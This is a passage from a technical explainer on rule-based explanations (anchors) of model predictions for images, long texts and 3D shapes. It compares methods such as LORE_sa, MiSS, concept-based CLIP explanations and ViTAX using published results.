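| Even or odd count of 20 features | 20 | 1 |
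| Two relevant features out of 50 | 2 | 1 |

For the man with the nine-condition rule, changing one feature would probably flip the prediction. But almost any change would do, so showing him only one could wrongly suggest that the changed feature had decided the outcome.

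## What can rules explain in images, long texts and other inputs with many features?

Rules can explain predictions about photographs, 3D shapes and long documents if someone first divides the input into a small number of parts that people recognize. A rule about those parts can be short, but it often applies only to the input it came from. The rule also depends heavily on what the explainer substitutes for the parts it removes.

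### Why rules use patches instead of pixels

A color photograph of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 numbers. A condition on any one of them would mean nothing to a person and could fail if the camera moved slightly. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use superpixels, which are patches of neighboring pixels that look alike. Each predicate is true if a particular patch is present.

Grouping features can make a rule much shorter without making the model simpler. In the majority vote of 101 features from the previous section, an anchor needed 16 conditions. Suppose those features are pixels, and the explainer groups them into ten patches of about ten pixels each. Fixing two patches fixes 20 pixels and gives a precision of 0.99, so two conditions are enough. If each patch is present in half of the altered images, the rule covers 25 percent of them. Written in pixels, the same rule would have 20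 conditions and cover about one image in a million.

Grouping pixels into patches also loses information. A rule based on patches doesn't show which pixels inside a patch matter, and it can't describe a property of the whole picture, such as a sepia tone.

### What the "beagle" anchor establishes

The anchor in the earlier "beagle" example consists of several patches that show parts of the dog. The network still classified some altered pictures as a beagle when the dog had no legs or seemed to be in the sky. This is informative because a person might have expected the network to need legs or a plausible background.

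But the finding applies to only one photograph. A different picture of a beagle doesn't contain the same patches, so the rule can't apply to it, and the rule's coverage counts only altered versions of the original. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can't be used to compare images. If the anchor for one beagle includes an ear and the anchor for another doesn't, the ear didn't necessarily matter more in the first picture. The method may have divided the two pictures into patches differently, or the pictures used to cover patches may have had a different effect.

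Patches are easier to interpret when removing one leaves a realistic image, as in a test of LORE_sa on handwritten digits. A random forest classified one digit as a 9, and LORE_sa's rule for that prediction included three patches. According to a counterfactual rule, the forest would have classified the digit as a 4 if one of those patches had been white, presumably because that would open the loop at the top.

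### Explaining a smaller part of the problem

Holding most of the input fixed can also produce a short rule. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about pictures, keeping the photograph unchanged and varying only the words of the question. When asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", the system answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and even to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?". The rule exposes a serious fault, although it applies only to questions about that photograph.

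A rule can also explain just part of an output. For a system that translates English into Portuguese, the researchers explained why a single word appeared in the translation. The Portuguese word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to, and the anchor for the feminine form "Esta" consisted of the words "This", "is" and "question". The researchers left rules for a complete output to future work.

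Broader predicates can also help. The same team explained how a program decides whether "play" is a noun or a verb. In "I went to a play yesterday", the anchor was "the previous word is a determiner". This condition covers "a play", "the play" and "this play", and anyone who knows some grammar can check it in a new sentence.

### The cost of a long document

Long texts lead to long rules and also slow the search. If a document has 400 different words and a greedy search draws ten samples for each candidate, finding a four-word rule takes about 16,000 queries, not counting the test against the threshold τ. If a large language model takes half a second per query and handles one at a time, the search lasts more than two hours.

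If the units were 20 sentences, a four-condition rule would need only about 740 queries, or six minutes. But a whole sentence, unlike a word, rarely recurs in other texts. Like a rule made of image patches, a rule made of sentences can therefore show which parts of one document were sufficient for the model's output, but it won't help a reader predict the output for the next document.

Reusing rules from earlier explanations, as Yu and colleagues did for Llama 3, saves time without changing the units.

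### How accuracy changes with the number of features

LORE_sa's developers tested how well explanations identify the right features as the total number grows. They built synthetic models with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 features, half of them sets of rules and half linear. Fewer than 32 of the features carried information, and the rest were random noise. For each kind of model and number of features, they generated 100 datasets and explained 1,000 instances from each.

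The F1 score measured how well the features in the explanation matched those in the model's actual logic. LORE_sa beat the other methods with up to 16 features. With more features, it did about as well as LIME and SHAP on the rule-based models and slightly worse on the linear ones.

The result for linear models is unsurprising, because a short rule must leave out many relevant features. If a linear model uses 20 features and a rule names five of them and no others, the rule's F1 score is only 0.4. A list of weights can include all 20. Noise may also have contributed. With 128 features, at least 97 were irrelevant, and a decision tree can easily split on an irrelevant feature that happens to match the predictions in its neighborhood.

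### Regions of 3D shapes

*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) applies rules to point clouds, which represent a 3D object as a set of points on its surface. It groups nearby points with similar curvature into 16 or 40 regions, depending on the dataset. It then looks for the smallest set of regions that preserves the prediction at least 85 percent of the time when the other regions are replaced with patches from other objects.

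Unlike Anchors, MiSS doesn't build its rule one condition at a time:

1. A logic solver proposes a group of regions, guided by the results of earlier tests.
2. The program queries the classifier on up to 500 altered shapes to estimate the group's precision.
3. If the group fails, the solver rules out that group and every smaller group inside it.
4. If the group passes, the solver looks only for groups with fewer regions.

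When no smaller candidates remain, the best group found is the smallest possible, provided that adding a region to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient. A classifier may break this assumption, because a longer rule can have lower precision, as the loan model showed when the condition "has a job" was added. If the search reaches its 60-second limit before ruling out all smaller candidates, the best group found may not be the smallest.

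Xing and Lagniez tested two classifiers, PointNet and PointMLP, on two collections of 3D objects. The last column gives the time MiSS takes if it stops at the first group that passes.

| Data and classifier | Precision: Anchors | Precision: MiSS | Coverage: Anchors | Coverage: MiSS | Seconds: Anchors | Seconds: MiSS | Seconds: MiSS, first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 58.6% | 87.0% | 35.2% | 14.9% | 52.9 | 39.0 | 22.7 |
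| ModelNet40, PointNet | 83.3% | 90.2% | 36.8% | 32.1% | 5.9 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 93.8% | 95.0% | 50.1% | 45.2% | 20.2 | 36.1 | 4.1 |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 95.8% | 97.2% | 48.9% | 46.3% | 8.3 | 20.9 | 3.6 |

MiSS is more precise than Anchors in every row, but the gain is large only in the first. Anchors' average precision there is 58.6 percent, so at least three in ten of its anchors must have been below 85 percent. Anchors has larger coverage in every row and is faster than the full MiSS search in three of the four. Stopping MiSS at the first group barely changed precision or coverage, so searching for a smaller group brought little benefit.

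We can also infer the length of the rules from their coverage. Under the published settings, each region stays in an altered shape half the time, so a rule with one region covers about 50 percent of the altered shapes and a rule with two covers about 25 percent. On ShapeNet, most rules from either method must therefore contain only one of the 40 regions.

One small piece of a chair is probably not enough to identify it. The method scales and moves each replacement patch to fit the gap, which probably leaves much of the object's outline intact. The classifier may be relying on that outline, which the rule doesn't include.

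MiSS also works on tables. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 64 features, its precision was 81.5 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for Anchors. But coverage fell from 46.5 to 31.0 percent, and the average time rose from 2 to 35 seconds.

### Concepts inside a vision model

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain image classifiers with a vocabulary of 150 to 300 named concepts, such as "harbor" and "forest", instead of unnamed image patches. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn each word into a direction in CLIP's internal space.

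For each image, the method translates the classifier's internal representation into CLIP's space, erases some of the concepts, translates the result back and checks whether the prediction has changed. An explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others, and from which no concept can be dropped. For some pictures of ships, "harbor" alone is enough. Because the method has to change the classifier's internal representation, it doesn't work on a black box that can only be queried.

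The team tested CLIP itself and two other networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. They explained groups of images that a model had treated alike, such as all the cats it classified correctly. A single image could have many explanations. For images of lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, one version of the method found more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image on average.

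A few explanations nevertheless covered most images. In each of the four groups that the paper examines most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one way of erasing concepts. Many other explanations each covered only a handful of images. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones.

"Cover" has a narrower meaning here than for an anchor. An explanation covers an image if the same set of concepts is also a minimal explanation for that image, and checking this requires running the classifier with the other concepts erased. The count includes only images that the model had already treated the same way, so it doesn't measure how often a new picture of a harbor would get the label "ship".

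Some of the most common explanations are strange. The top five for satellite images of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal", each by itself. One for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". CLIP was the classifier in these cases, so a poor translation between two models is an unlikely cause. CLIP may be relying on something irrelevant, or the direction labeled "fairy" may respond to a visual pattern that has nothing to do with fairies, and the word alone isn't enough to tell which.

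Canizales and colleagues plan to extend the method to language models. They expect the explanations will then have to account for time, because these models generate text step by step.

### Proofs about individual pixels

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTAX. This method lets the selected pixels change by a limited amount and holds the rest fixed, the reverse of an anchor, which holds the selected features fixed while the rest change.

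ViTAX starts with a mistake that the user specifies, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 kph limit. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for the wrong class. It then works down the ranking to find the largest set of top pixels for which a verifier can prove that no allowed change to them would switch the prediction to the wrong class. The proof requires access to the network's internal structure.

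Wang and colleagues compared ViTAX with an adapted version of Anchors on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Measure | MNIST: Anchors | MNIST: ViTAX | GTSRB: Anchors | GTSRB: ViTAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the feared class | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Features selected | 42 | 121 | 75 | 31 |
| Seconds | 4.1 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 47.2 |

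The first measure, which the paper calls fidelity, favors ViTAX. It shows how far changes to the selected pixels can push the prediction toward the feared class, and ViTAX selects pixels for that purpose. Anchors selects features that preserve the prediction and doesn't use the feared class.

The paper also treats smaller feature sets as better. But ViTAX returns the largest set it can prove safe, so a small set may simply mean the network is easy to fool.

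The robustness figures are more informative about anchors. They measure how often the prediction did not switch to the feared class when the team kept the selected features and replaced everything else with values from images of that class. For anchors on traffic signs, the prediction switched 44 percent of the time. The adapted search aimed for a high precision, such as 0.95, but measured it with other replacement values. Anchors that seemed reliable under one kind of replacement were much less reliable under another.

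Neither method gives a readable rule here. A heat map can display 121 pixels, but no one could remember a rule with 121 conditions or apply it to another handwritten digit.

### Choosing between a rule and weights

*When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2022) presents Adapted Post-hoc Explanations (APE), a method that tests whether a linear explanation suits each instance and gives a rule if it doesn't. Delaunay's thesis argues more broadly that no single technique can suit all kinds of data and users.

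The models from earlier sections show why the choice between rules and weights can matter. A short rule suits the payment model that only checks whether the card and the shop are both foreign or both domestic, because a linear model can get at most three of the four combinations right. Weights suit the majority-vote model, and neither form suits a model that checks whether a count is even.

For images, the choice of units matters more than the choice between rules and weights, because weights on thousands of pixels are no easier to read than a rule about them.

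### Simpler rules and simpler wording

Some of these remedies make the explanation itself simpler. A better search removes conditions that the prediction doesn't need, although it can't shorten the rule for a majority vote, because no short rule works there. Replacing the rule with feature weights helps when the prediction depends on the combined effect of many features. Holding the photograph fixed and varying only the question also gives a shorter rule, but the rule applies only to that photograph.

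Patches and concepts can instead hide the complexity. One test is whether a reader could decide, without running the model, if a new input satisfies the rule. "The previous word is a determiner" passes, as does "at least 51 of the 101 features are true", although it takes some counting. A patch fails because the reader can't find it in another photograph. "Harbor" also fails because it refers to a direction inside CLIP, which is itself a network the reader can't inspect.

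A test on new photographs could still justify a concept rule's short wording. People could label several hundred photographs by whether they show a harbor, and researchers could then count how often the classifier predicts "ship" for those that do. This would measure the rule's precision using a predicate that people can check for themselves. If the precision were low, "harbor" would be a misleading name for whatever the classifier had detected.
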